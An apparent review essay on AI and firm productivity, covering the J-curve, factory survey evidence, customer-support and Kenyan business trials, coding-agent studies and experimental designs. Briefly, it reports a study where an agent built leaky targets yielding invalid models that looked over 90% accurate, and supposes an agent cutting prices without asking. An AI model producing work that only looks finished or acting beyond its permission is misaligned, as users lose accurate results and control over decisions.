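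Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make goods worth 100 a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work and train colleagues. The new routines then add 3 a year to each employee's output.

| | Before AI | Year of the redesign | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees on redesign and training | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,300 |
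| Measured output per employee | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| New routines and skills, valued at cost | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Output per employee, including them | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by about 14%, roughly a J shape on a graph. But the firm was just as productive during the redesign as before it, since it produced 9,000 of goods and 1,000 of know-how. The later rise is misleading too. Total factor productivity should account for all the capital a firm uses, but statisticians don't measure the know-how, so they count the extra 300 a year as greater efficiency rather than as the return on an investment.

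Syverson (2022) presents the J-curve as a measurement problem in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides based on the article. The measurement error can be large. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. That figure reflects decades of computerisation, not AI in particular.

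The fall in productivity can also be real. If the new system keeps stopping the production line, the 90 employees still making goods might produce 8,500 instead of 9,000. Adding the know-how, worth 1,000, brings output to 9,500, so productivity has still fallen by 5%. If the redesign fails, the know-how is worth nothing and the whole measured fall is real.

McElheran and colleagues describe how AI could cause such losses in a factory. An algorithm that controls a production line may learn by trying new settings, and the line produces less whenever a new setting is worse than the old one. Managers who don't yet trust the system may also keep a backup line running beside it.

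### What happened in American factories

In the December 2025 version of their study, they look for these losses in two datasets. The main one is a 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants, which on average had 170 employees and were 29 years old. The survey was mandatory and 67.6% of plants responded, but according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, it left out about 187,000 small and medium-sized single-plant companies. The results therefore mostly describe larger companies' plants.

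Plant managers reported whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as cameras that recognise images. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. Only about 23% of plants used any, so most were at the bottom of the index. A difference of one standard deviation in the index is therefore not the same as the difference between using AI and not using it.

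Plants with more AI produced more, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. Among plants that also had similar management practices, staff education and other technology, output per worker was about the same regardless of AI use. When the researchers also accounted for buildings and machinery, plants one standard deviation higher on the AI index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning they needed more capital to produce about as much per worker as similar plants.

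The other data cover about 55,000 manufacturing firms in both 2012 and 2017. The researchers assume that none of them used AI in 2012. Firms with one standard deviation more AI by 2017 lost about 1.9% of their productivity and 2.6% of their sales relative to other firms.

Both results could overstate the losses if firms adopted AI because they were already in trouble. In the plant survey, plants with lower output per worker in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021, though the link was significant only at the 10% level. In a shorter paper on the same survey, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that earlier productivity did not predict AI use. The more common concern is that strong firms adopt AI first, which would make the true losses larger than these estimates.

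### How 1% becomes 44%

To deal with selection, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which was whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. They produced about 6% less per worker, with the same controls except capital.

If AI alone explains that gap, 0.083 standard deviations more AI lowers output per worker by 6%. A full standard deviation is about 12 times as much, and a 6% loss compounded 12 times is about 54%. The same calculation for total factor productivity gives a loss of 44%, with a 95% range from about 13% to 65%. The estimated profit loss is $11.3 million a year, slightly more than the average plant earned. An April 2025 version by McElheran and colleagues gave a productivity loss of about 60 percentage points, probably much the same estimate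 before conversion from logarithms.

The 44% applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on their AI expertise. For example, a packaging plant that expects a modest gain from cameras might install them only because someone there already knows how. A car factory that expects cameras to save it millions will use them anyway and hire an engineer if it needs one. A workshop that makes one-off staircases will not use them even if its manager knows a lot about AI. AI use in the factory and the workshop doesn't depend on the manager's answer, so neither affects the estimate.

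McElheran and colleagues estimate that such marginal plants make up about 3% of the sample. They were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants and to use a lot of cloud computing, but much less likely to have digitised most of their information or to share a site with headquarters. They may therefore have wanted to use AI but lacked the data or the support from senior managers to make it work. The estimate leaves out the plants with most to gain from AI, so it doesn't show that AI nearly halved productivity at a typical user.

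### Is AI expertise a good instrument?

The estimate is right only if the manager's answer about expertise is related to productivity solely through AI use. But AI expertise may be part of a plant's wider human capital. A plant that understands AI may also have better engineers, who would raise productivity without any AI. The controls for degrees and management practices address some of this problem, and most of the managers started their jobs before AI skills were much in demand.

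If plants with AI expertise also had better engineers, the engineers should have raised productivity. These plants were still less productive, so correcting for the engineers would make the estimated loss from AI larger.

A bias in the opposite direction is harder to dismiss. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100%, so each manager seems to have chosen only one. Plants whose managers chose another barrier therefore count as not lacking expertise, and most of those managers chose cost or the lack of a use for AI. A manager who names expertise may already have found a use for AI and the money to pay for it, which suggests a healthier plant. This fits British data, in which better-managed firms were more likely to say that they lacked AI expertise.

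Plants that did not report a lack of expertise might then have been less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, and the method would multiply that difference by 12. If such reasons explained half the gap, the estimated loss of total factor productivity would fall from 44% to about 25%. Controlling for management reduces this problem, but a survey score measures management too roughly to remove it.

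The researchers tested the instrument on two groups of plants where expertise should make no difference to AI use. The first was workshops that make small, varied orders, which give AI too little repeated data to learn from. The second was plants owned by single-plant companies, which may be too small to justify the cost. In both groups, plants that did not report a lack of expertise used no more AI than those that reported one, so AI could not explain any productivity gap between them. The gaps were small, about 2% and 1%, and not statistically significant, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the 6% in the full sample.

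They also tried using a different answer to the same question as the instrument: that AI was already in wide or increasing use at the plant. Plants whose managers gave this answer did use much more AI, but the estimated effect on output per worker was slightly positive and not statistically significant. So using answers to the question about barriers as an instrument doesn't automatically produce an estimated loss. The result also suggests that plants that used AI widely had avoided the worst losses, although managers who had tried AI and dropped it would not have given this answer.

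The evidence that productivity falls is stronger than the evidence on how much it falls. The survey, the firm data and the instrumental-variable estimate all indicate a fall, and they have different weaknesses. Only the instrumental-variable estimate indicates a fall of more than a few per cent.

### What changed inside the plants

The researchers also looked for physical signs of disruption, because accounting alone could not explain a buildup of unfinished goods. Using the same instrument, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use added $2.9 million to the growth of a plant's work in progress, the goods it has started but not finished. The average plant's work in progress grew by $445,000. Because many American factories deliberately keep this stock low to reveal problems quickly, a buildup suggests that the stages of production were no longer well coordinated.

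Plants with more AI also had about 50% more robots and about 43% fewer employees. Robots are a visible investment, and installing them can disrupt a production line. The job losses are harder to interpret, because AI may have replaced workers or plants may have been dismissing people whose skills suited the old process. These estimates apply to the same marginal plants as the 44% estimate and rely on the same instrument, so a flaw in the instrument would undermine them too. They support the view that some of the disruption was real. But they don't include the value of the know-how that plants were building, so they can't show how much of the measured fall was only an accounting effect.

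Productivity losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where the estimated effect on total factor productivity was 68% worse than at younger plants. Younger plants showed no significant loss. Old plants with more AI also scored lower on structured management practices, by 0.83 standard deviations relative to the effect at younger plants. The largest differences were in whether ordinary workers reviewed performance indicators and knew the production targets.

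McElheran and colleagues discuss an earlier study of an American car plant that shows why this could matter. Line workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix the problems and warn others doing similar jobs. If a plant like this installed cameras to find defects, workers might stop writing notes. The cameras would record a misaligned door, but workers might no longer report that the clamp holding it slips in cold weather.

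#### Does lost management explain half the loss?

By one estimate, the decline in management practices accounts for roughly half of the 68% productivity loss at old plants. Based on the effect of management in an experiment with Indian manufacturers, a fall of 0.83 standard deviations in management practices would lower productivity by about 32%. An alternative calculation, based on American plants, gives 29%.

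Management's share of the productivity loss depends on which loss is counted first. If worse management cuts productivity from 100 to 68, and other causes then cut it to 32, management accounts for 32 of the 68 points lost. If the other causes come first, they cut productivity to about 47, and management accounts for only 15 points. Using logarithms gives a share of about 35% regardless of the order. The April 2025 version also put the share at about one-third.

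The calculation has a deeper problem, because the regression that gives the 68% already controls for each plant's management practices. If that control worked perfectly, the 68% would exclude any loss caused by worse management, and management could not explain half of it. The control is imperfect, so some of the loss may still be due to management, but the calculation cannot show how much.

The study also appears to compare management scores across plants in 2021 rather than track each plant's score from before AI adoption to after, so old plants that found AI easy to adopt may have had looser routines to begin with. A lower score may also be harmless if AI has made a routine unnecessary. Still, the results raise the possibility that adopting AI can weaken the routines that made a firm well managed, even if good management helps the firm to use AI. The theory of complements leaves this out.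 A plant that keeps its weekly reviews until the new system has been shown to work might lose less.

### Do firms recover?

The upward part of the J-curve appears among firms that were using AI in 2017. By 2021, those that used one standard deviation more AI had grown faster, by about 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. Manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% overall in those years, so the early job cuts did not necessarily last.

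However, the recovery in productivity is small compared with the fall. Firms lost about 1.9% between 2012 and 2017 and regained about 0.3% over the next four years. The two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways, but they suggest that the average adopter had not caught up by 2021 and that the J-curve was still incomplete.

The effect of AI varies greatly with a firm's age. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use at firms of different ages, calculated from the study's published coefficients.

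| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

On these figures, productivity did not fall at young firms, while at very old firms it fell furthest and did not recover. The study's introduction says that AI raised productivity growth among young businesses by roughly 2%, but the equation gives that figure only for a firm about one year old. The age difference in later productivity growth is also significant only at the 10% level. Still, the pattern fits the idea that established firms lose more because they have more working routines to disrupt.

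The size of the loss also depended on a firm's strategy. Firms that put more emphasis than average on new products and markets lost about 1% of their productivity between 2012 and 2017, while firms with an average emphasis lost about 2.4%. A strategy of cutting costs did not reduce the loss. One explanation is that a growing firm can spread the cost of an AI system over more output.

The later growth figures include only firms that survived until 2021. Suppose ten firms adopt AI, two lose so much that they close, and the other eight grow by 1%. Measured growth among the survivors would be 1%, even if the ten firms together had lost money. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates are weaker than those for the initial losses and probably too favourable. The study cannot show when a typical firm breaks even, because it does not record the year each firm adopted AI.

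#### Gains at sister plants

What a company learns at one factory may benefit its others. For example, it could train a camera system at its Ohio plant, losing some production there, and then install the finished version in Texas. McElheran and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more AI at a company's other plants raised a plant's output per worker by about 40%. A study of the Ohio plant alone would measure the lost production but not the gain in Texas.

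The 40% is probably too high. The instrument for AI elsewhere in the company is the number of other plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise. Nearly nine in ten managers did not name it, so the instrument is close to a count of the company's other plants. Large companies have other advantages, such as cheaper materials and better-known brands, and the listed controls include whether a company has more than one plant but not how many. Gains at sister plants are plausible, but the 40% may include some of the benefits of belonging to a large company.

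### Will chatbots and agents cause the same losses?

All of these factories adopted their AI before ChatGPT was released. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", but a chatbot subscription is much closer to that than a camera system on a production line. An employee who gets a bad draft of a letter can delete it and write her own without interrupting anyone else's work. The initial fall in productivity should therefore be smaller with chatbots. In the four-country survey, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity in either direction, which would be surprising if large losses were common.

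There is little direct evidence that generative AI produces a J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) studied American banks around the quarter in which each first mentioned generative AI in its official filings. Before that quarter, their return on assets declined relative to that of similar banks, until it was about 0.10 percentage points lower. In the quarter of the first mention, it jumped to 0.30 points higher. The study interprets the decline as the cost of preparing for AI.

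The timing makes that interpretation doubtful. Banks may have used AI for months before mentioning it, or mentioned it before using it, and a reorganisation is unlikely to bring benefits in the same quarter a bank announces it. Banks may also prefer to announce new technology when they have good results to report. Another problem is that return on assets measures profit, which can rise with interest rates or fall with bad loans while productivity stays the same.

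*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software development is at the bottom of its own J-curve because firms have adopted AI coding tools faster than they have learned to specify the work and check the results. This is a plausible account of what firms lack, but the paper does not estimate a fall in productivity or a later rise.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues instead attribute most of the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. National figures cannot settle the question, because they don't separate firms that have finished reorganising from those that have not started. If the J-curve is right, they would also overstate the improvement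 during the harvest phase.

The J-curve is also easy to cite whenever results are disappointing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found modest effects of generative AI in the wider economy and suggested that slow organisational change was a likely reason. But we can't tell from small gains now whether larger ones will follow. Tracking the same firms for several years would help, especially if researchers recorded when each firm adopted AI and which firms closed.

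AI agents may resemble the factory systems more than chatbots do, because they take over whole processes that other people depend on. If agents settle most of an insurer's claims, handlers may stop meeting to discuss the difficult ones, and the firm could lose its best source of information about what goes wrong. Handlers who use a chatbot only to draft letters would still hold those meetings. Researchers could test this by measuring management practices before firms introduce agents and again a year or two later.

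## Does AI help weaker workers and weaker firms catch up?

AI may supply the skill that a worker or firm lacks. A new claims handler who doesn't know how to word a refusal can get the wording from an AI assistant, and a shopkeeper who can't afford a consultant can ask a chatbot for advice. If this works, the least skilled should gain most, and workers and firms would not need to be skilled already to gain from AI. Experiments with workers doing a set task mostly support this argument, but a large trial with small businesses found the opposite.

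### Novices in a call centre

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. Most worked in the Philippines, for a large business software company or its contractors. From late 2020 the company gradually gave agents a tool that ran on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. It suggested replies during each chat, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Because agents got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare changes in the performance of agents who had it with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it.

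| Agents, grouped by skill or experience before AI | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Among the most skilled fifth of agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

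Managers decided who got the tool and when, and the agents they chose were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for the rest. The main estimate compares agents with their own earlier performance, so a permanent advantage cannot explain the result. A pilot that randomly chose which of about 50 agents got the tool gave similar results, but the researchers had no records of its control group, so they used all other agents without the tool as the comparison.

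The tool probably helped novices because its training gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how quickly. The tool could therefore pick up habits that experts might struggle to explain, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because when it failed and gave no suggestions, those who had been using it still finished chats in 15% to 25% less time than before they had it. Failures were rare, though, and the chats during them may have been unusual.

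These results are good evidence that a worker doesn't need much skill to gain from AI, but much weaker evidence that a firm doesn't need good management, because this employer already had many of the routines that a management survey measures. It tracked each agent's speed, success rate and customer ratings, and paid bonuses for meeting targets. Managers gave each agent feedback every week. Agents took a three-hour course before using the tool, and managers put members of the same team in different sessions to avoid disrupting the service.

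A firm with no record of which chats had gone well could not have trained the tool this way. A general chatbot needs no such preparation, but it hasn't learned from the firm's own experts. The firm still needed expertise, which its best agents supplied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if those agents now rely on the tool's suggestions, later versions may have fewer new solutions to learn from.

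Other experiments also suggest that weaker workers gain more from AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings but may have disrupted the way top performers worked. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that an AI assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by 26%, and that less experienced developers gained most. In a separate trial, 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected to be at least 20% faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since.

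AI can also substitute for some general education, but mostly while people are using it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated participants but did not close it, partly because the more educated used it somewhat more effectively. When everyone then worked without AI, a sizeable gap reappeared. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated among them kept part of their gain.

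### Advice for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* that running a business is less well defined than customer service, where each customer's question sets the task. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and randomly gave half of them a GPT-4 business adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The other half received business guides written for small firms in developing countries. Such guides rarely have any effect, and only one entrepreneur in the study mentioned using them.

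Over the next two months, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it lowered performance by nearly 10% at businesses that had been below the median before the trial, and may have raised it by over 15% at those above the median.

The losses at weaker businesses are better established than the gains at stronger ones. After Otis and colleagues adjusted for the number of effects they tested, the losses and the difference between the two groups remained significant at the 5% level, but the gains were significant only at the 10% level.

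#### Choosing which advice to follow

Weaker and stronger businesses asked the AI adviser similar questions and got similar advice. A computer model could not predict from the questions whether a business was strong or weak any better than by guessing. The average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they followed. Among weaker businesses without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and having the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger businesses with the adviser made more specific changes. For example, one internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and another business found a different source of power for blackouts.

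Price cuts are easy to recommend but often a mistake. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a week at $10 each, and each item costs it $7, so it earns $300. If it cuts the price to $9, it earns $2 per item and has to sell 150 items to earn the same $300. An owner who knows the customers may realise that sales won't rise that much, but the AI adviser had only the information the owner typed in.

In the call centre, by contrast, the tool drew its suggestions from chats about the same kind of problem, and following them was usually a good idea. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Part of that difference may be because agents followed the tool more when it suited their work. Still, a novice could do well just by accepting its suggestions. The Kenyan adviser gave both good and bad ideas, and an owner who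 couldn't tell them apart might have been better off without it.

Judgement may be just part of the explanation. Otis and colleagues analysed the texts only after finding the unexpected result, and the performance measure reflects money rather than skill. A strong business may have had a better location or more cash. An owner with no savings can cut prices immediately, but buying gaming accessories takes money. The trial shows that businesses already doing well got more from AI advice, but it can't show that better management was the reason.

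### When skill raises the gain

Practice with AI did not seem to help the Kenyan owners, since those who had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial gained about as much from the adviser as the others. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* found that skill with AI did matter in an experiment with 179 students, mostly engineers, at Texas A&M University. They spent three days teaching themselves how language models work, some using only the free version of ChatGPT and others using anything except AI. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% in the final exam, compared with 48% for the rest. Students' grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not predict how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their skill in questioning the AI and checking its answers did. Students who started with little knowledge gained most if they had this skill.

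This suggests that a new skill could replace the old ones, but the evidence is fragile. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* first says that students rated their own skill in working with AI before the experiment, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour instead. If students rated themselves, the ratings may have measured confidence rather than skill. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at using them may have had an advantage that wouldn't carry over to a subject like tax law. In addition, 20 students dropped out of the group without AI, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group.

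AI can also widen gaps between workers by changing which part of a job they do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without a chatbot that handled the first part of the conversation and passed on only the customers who were interested. Highly skilled agents worked at least as fast as before, while less skilled agents slowed down because they were left with the difficult customers. The chatbot took over the easy part of the work, whereas the AI in the support centre helped novices with the hard part. Managers therefore have some influence over who benefits when they choose which tasks to give to AI.

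### Smaller gaps between workers, larger gaps between firms

AI could help novices catch up with experts in every firm and still let good firms pull further ahead of bad ones. Suppose two insurance offices each employ five novices, who process ten claims a day each, and five experts, who process 16 each. Both offices buy the same AI assistant, which raises the novices to 14 claims and makes no difference to the experts. At office A, a supervisor has to approve every claim and can manage only 135 a day, so the office's total rises from 130 to just 135. Office B lets its handlers approve small claims themselves. It also uses AI to spot missing documents when claims arrive, which saves each handler enough time to process one more claim a day, and its total rises from 130 to 160.

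| Claims per day | Both offices before AI | Office A with AI | Office B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each novice | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Each expert | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Gap between novice and expert | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Processed by all ten handlers | 130 | 150 | 160 |
| Settled by the office | 130 | 135 | 160 |

AI narrows the gap between novices and experts from six claims to two at both offices, but it widens the gap between the offices from zero to 25 claims. An experiment at office A that counted processed claims would show a 40% rise in novices' productivity, while the firm's accounts would show a gain of about 4%. Office A's approval rule did not limit output before AI, because the supervisor could keep up with 130 claims. A weakness in management may therefore do no harm until workers speed up.

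The gap could easily narrow instead. Suppose office A had eight novices and two experts, office B had two novices and eight experts, and neither had a bottleneck or found a second use for AI. Before AI, A would settle 112 claims and B 148. With AI, A would settle 144 and B 156, so the gap would fall from 36 to 12. AI should help weak firms catch up if they are weak mainly because their staff lack skills that AI can supply, but it probably won't if they are weak because they choose poor uses for their tools or don't reorganise.

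The evidence on firms weakly suggests that AI widens the gaps between them. In the European data, large firms had larger estimated productivity gains, though those estimates may reflect good management as well as AI. The Kenyan trial has a better design, but in such small businesses the owner is both the manager and one of the main workers. The difference between its results and those from the call centre may therefore depend less on whether AI is helping a firm or a worker than on whether the user has to choose what to use it for. A freelance designer who makes that choice may be in the same position as the Kenyan owners.

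Even ambitious firms seem to find it difficult to identify good uses for AI. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Those that learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. The start-ups already had access to AI, so they lacked ideas about where to apply it. This suggests that weaker firms could catch up if someone shows them what to copy.

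### Do more capable agents reduce the need for skill?

AI agents could replace some of the skill that chatbots still require of their users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations achieved what Anthropic calls verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. A lawyer who wants a program to find missing clauses in contracts may no longer need a programmer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people's requests to Perplexity's agent crossed occupational boundaries more often than their requests to the company's AI search tool.

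The opposing view is that agents leave workers needing less skill to do the work and more to delegate and check it. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it. Knowledge of the task mattered more than a background in coding.

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
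|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates are from a comparison of sessions with similar kinds of work, task value and subject. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a program must apply to the accounts and notice when it breaks one.

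However, an AI model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the work afterwards.

The higher success rate also doesn't show that experts gained more from the agent, because nobody attempted the same tasks without it. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 20%, the agent would have added 14 percentage points for novices and no more than 13 for experts. Experts can therefore succeed more often than novices with AI even when AI narrows the gap between them.

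#### Work that only looks finished

Checking an agent's work is hardest when it looks complete. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same agent and half an hour for a test that a large software company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute.

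Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, and then use the number of meetings to predict departures. Such a model appears to be more than 90% accurate but does not help predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 made this mistake.

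Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, and they tended to finish less. A manager who counted finished reports would therefore have favored the participants who delegated more, despite their higher risk of invalid solutions. Trusting the agent made people more confident, but their work was no better.

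Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Twenty people are too few to measure the value of expertise precisely, and the researchers chose a task they knew the agent would get wrong. The real test allowed applicants several days, so experts might have finished more with extra time. No group worked without an agent, so the study can't show whether novices gained less than experts. A better agent might avoid this mistake, but novices would still have trouble spotting any that remained.

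#### The firm's part in using agents

Use of AI agents varies widely between settings, which suggests that access to them isn't enough. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. By June 2026, 17.3% of active users on OpenAI's business plans had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal plans and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. The researchers, several of whom work for OpenAI, attribute these differences to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing results.

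The study's data can't separate these causes. Many people on personal plans have no work that needs an agent, and OpenAI's staff know the technology unusually well and can use it without limits. The study also measures use rather than results. The volume of text that OpenAI's median legal employee generated with AI rose 13-fold in seven months, but the legal department's useful work may not have risen as much.

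AI agents may also give firms a new way to spread expertise. About 27% of Codex users relied on saved instructions for complex workflows, and they can share these instructions with others. A senior accountant could write down how to reconcile a difficult account, and every junior colleague's agent could follow the same steps. This would resemble the call-centre tool, which passed on the best workers' habits, but would not need thousands of labelled chats. The firm would still need to have such an accountant, give her time to write the instructions, and update them when the rules change.

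None of these studies randomly gave agents to workers of different skill at both well-managed and badly managed firms, then checked later whether the work was still sound. It is therefore unclear whether agents reduce the total need for skill or only change which skills are scarce. The answer may also differ between workers and firms. An agent with access to a Kenyan shop's accounts could calculate that a price cut would lose money, which might protect a weak owner from bad advice. But the owner would still have to decide whether to trust the calculation, and an agent with permission to set prices could make a money-losing cut without asking.

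## Does better management or training cause larger gains from AI?

A firm that is thinking of paying for management training needs to know whether it would then gain more from AI than it would without the training. Let Y(AI, management) be one particular firm's output next year, with 1 and 0 again standing for yes and no. The causal claim is that, for the average firm,

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) > Y(1,0) − Y(0,0).

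This resembles the earlier definition of complements, but all four outputs now belong to the same firm, using the same AI. The firm will produce only one of these outputs next year, so researchers have to estimate the other three from other firms, which may differ in more than their AI and their management.

Skills and training could take the place of management in the formula, but those would be separate claims that need their own evidence.

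### What else could produce the same pattern?

Well-managed firms may gain more from AI because of something else that also improves their management. A firm with plenty of cash can pay for consultants, training and a good AI system, and can wait longer for the system to pay off. A large firm needs formal routines because its managers can't know everyone, and it can spread the cost of AI over more sales. Strong competition may push a firm both to manage its staff well and to get the most out of its software. An ambitious chief executive may set targets, hire able people and choose a good first project for AI. In all these cases, improving another firm's management might not increase its gain from AI.

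Firms with one of these advantages tend to have the others. In the European data used by Aldasoro and colleagues, 71% of AI users had a formal system for tracking key performance indicators, compared with 46% of non-users. The typical AI user also had more than three times the assets of the typical non-user, and 4% of users had issued new bonds or shares, compared with 1% of non-users.

Good data are harder to classify. They are a rival explanation to management if a wholesaler has them only because it has sold online for twenty years, but part of how management helps if better managers started keeping the records. A single survey rarely shows which is true.

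AI can also change management. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured organisational capital from workers' job descriptions. They conclude that AI investment raises productivity by creating this capital, as staff learn how to produce more efficiently at their own firm. If so, a researcher who measured organisational capital after adoption might find the most at firms where AI had worked best, even if every firm had started with the same amount. Measuring after adoption could also understate management's effect, since McElheran and colleagues found fewer structured management practices at old factories with more AI.

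### What the main designs leave open

Studies without an experiment address only some of these rival explanations. *Artificial intelligence and firm level productivity*, for example, used data from 2013 to 2024 to follow Irish firms over time and compare those that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The average gains were small, delayed and short-lived. They were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing or business administration. Good managers may contribute by choosing such purposes, but some firms may simply have had more marketing to do.

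| Design | What varies | What the design holds fixed | Main rival that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management scores from before AI use (Coyle and colleagues) | Management score in 2020 | Size, age, industry, region, earlier productivity | Ambitious leaders and skilled staff; the outcome is adoption, not gains |
| Tracking firms as they adopt AI (*Artificial intelligence and firm level productivity*) | Whether and when a firm adopts AI | Lasting differences between firms | Other changes made at the same time |
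| Predictions from similar US firms (Aldasoro and colleagues) | Predicted AI use and each firm's own training budget | Size, age, finances, country, sector, year | Money and good management behind the training budget |
| AI expertise as an instrumental variable (McElheran and colleagues) | AI use linked to a plant's expertise | Management, education, other technology | Other strengths or problems of plants with expertise |
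| Random access to AI (Otis and colleagues) | Access to an AI adviser | Everything else, on average | Whatever else separates strong businesses from weak ones |

#### Why random access to AI is not enough

Suppose a lottery decides which firms get AI. Every winner gains 1, plus another 1 if it is well managed and another 5 if it has clean data. Among well-managed firms, 80% have clean data, compared with 20% of badly managed ones. The average gain is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 at well-managed firms and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 at badly managed ones. The lottery lets a researcher correctly estimate both averages, which differ by 4. But if a badly managed firm improved only its management, its gain would rise by just 1.

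A valid instrumental variable for AI adoption has the same limit. It can remove bias from the estimate of AI's effect within each group of firms, but it does not make assignment to the groups random. The difference of 4 is useful to a vendor who wants to know which customers will benefit most, but a government deciding whether to pay for management training needs the figure of 1. The Kenyan trial is limited in the same way. The AI adviser's effect was 0.27 standard deviations larger for owners who had been doing well beforehand, but their earlier performance was not randomly assigned.

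As with the American factories, an instrumental variable can measure AI's effect only at firms whose adoption depends on it. If the instrument is a subsidy, most well-managed firms with much to gain may have bought AI already, so the subsidy changes the decision only at those with doubtful gains. Among badly managed firms, it may also lead some with a lot to gain to adopt. Comparing the two groups could then make it look as if good management doesn't increase the gains from AI, or even reduces them.

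### The experiment that would answer the question

A convincing test would assign both AI and management support at random, which creates four groups.

| | No management support | Management support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | A | B |
| AI support | C | D |

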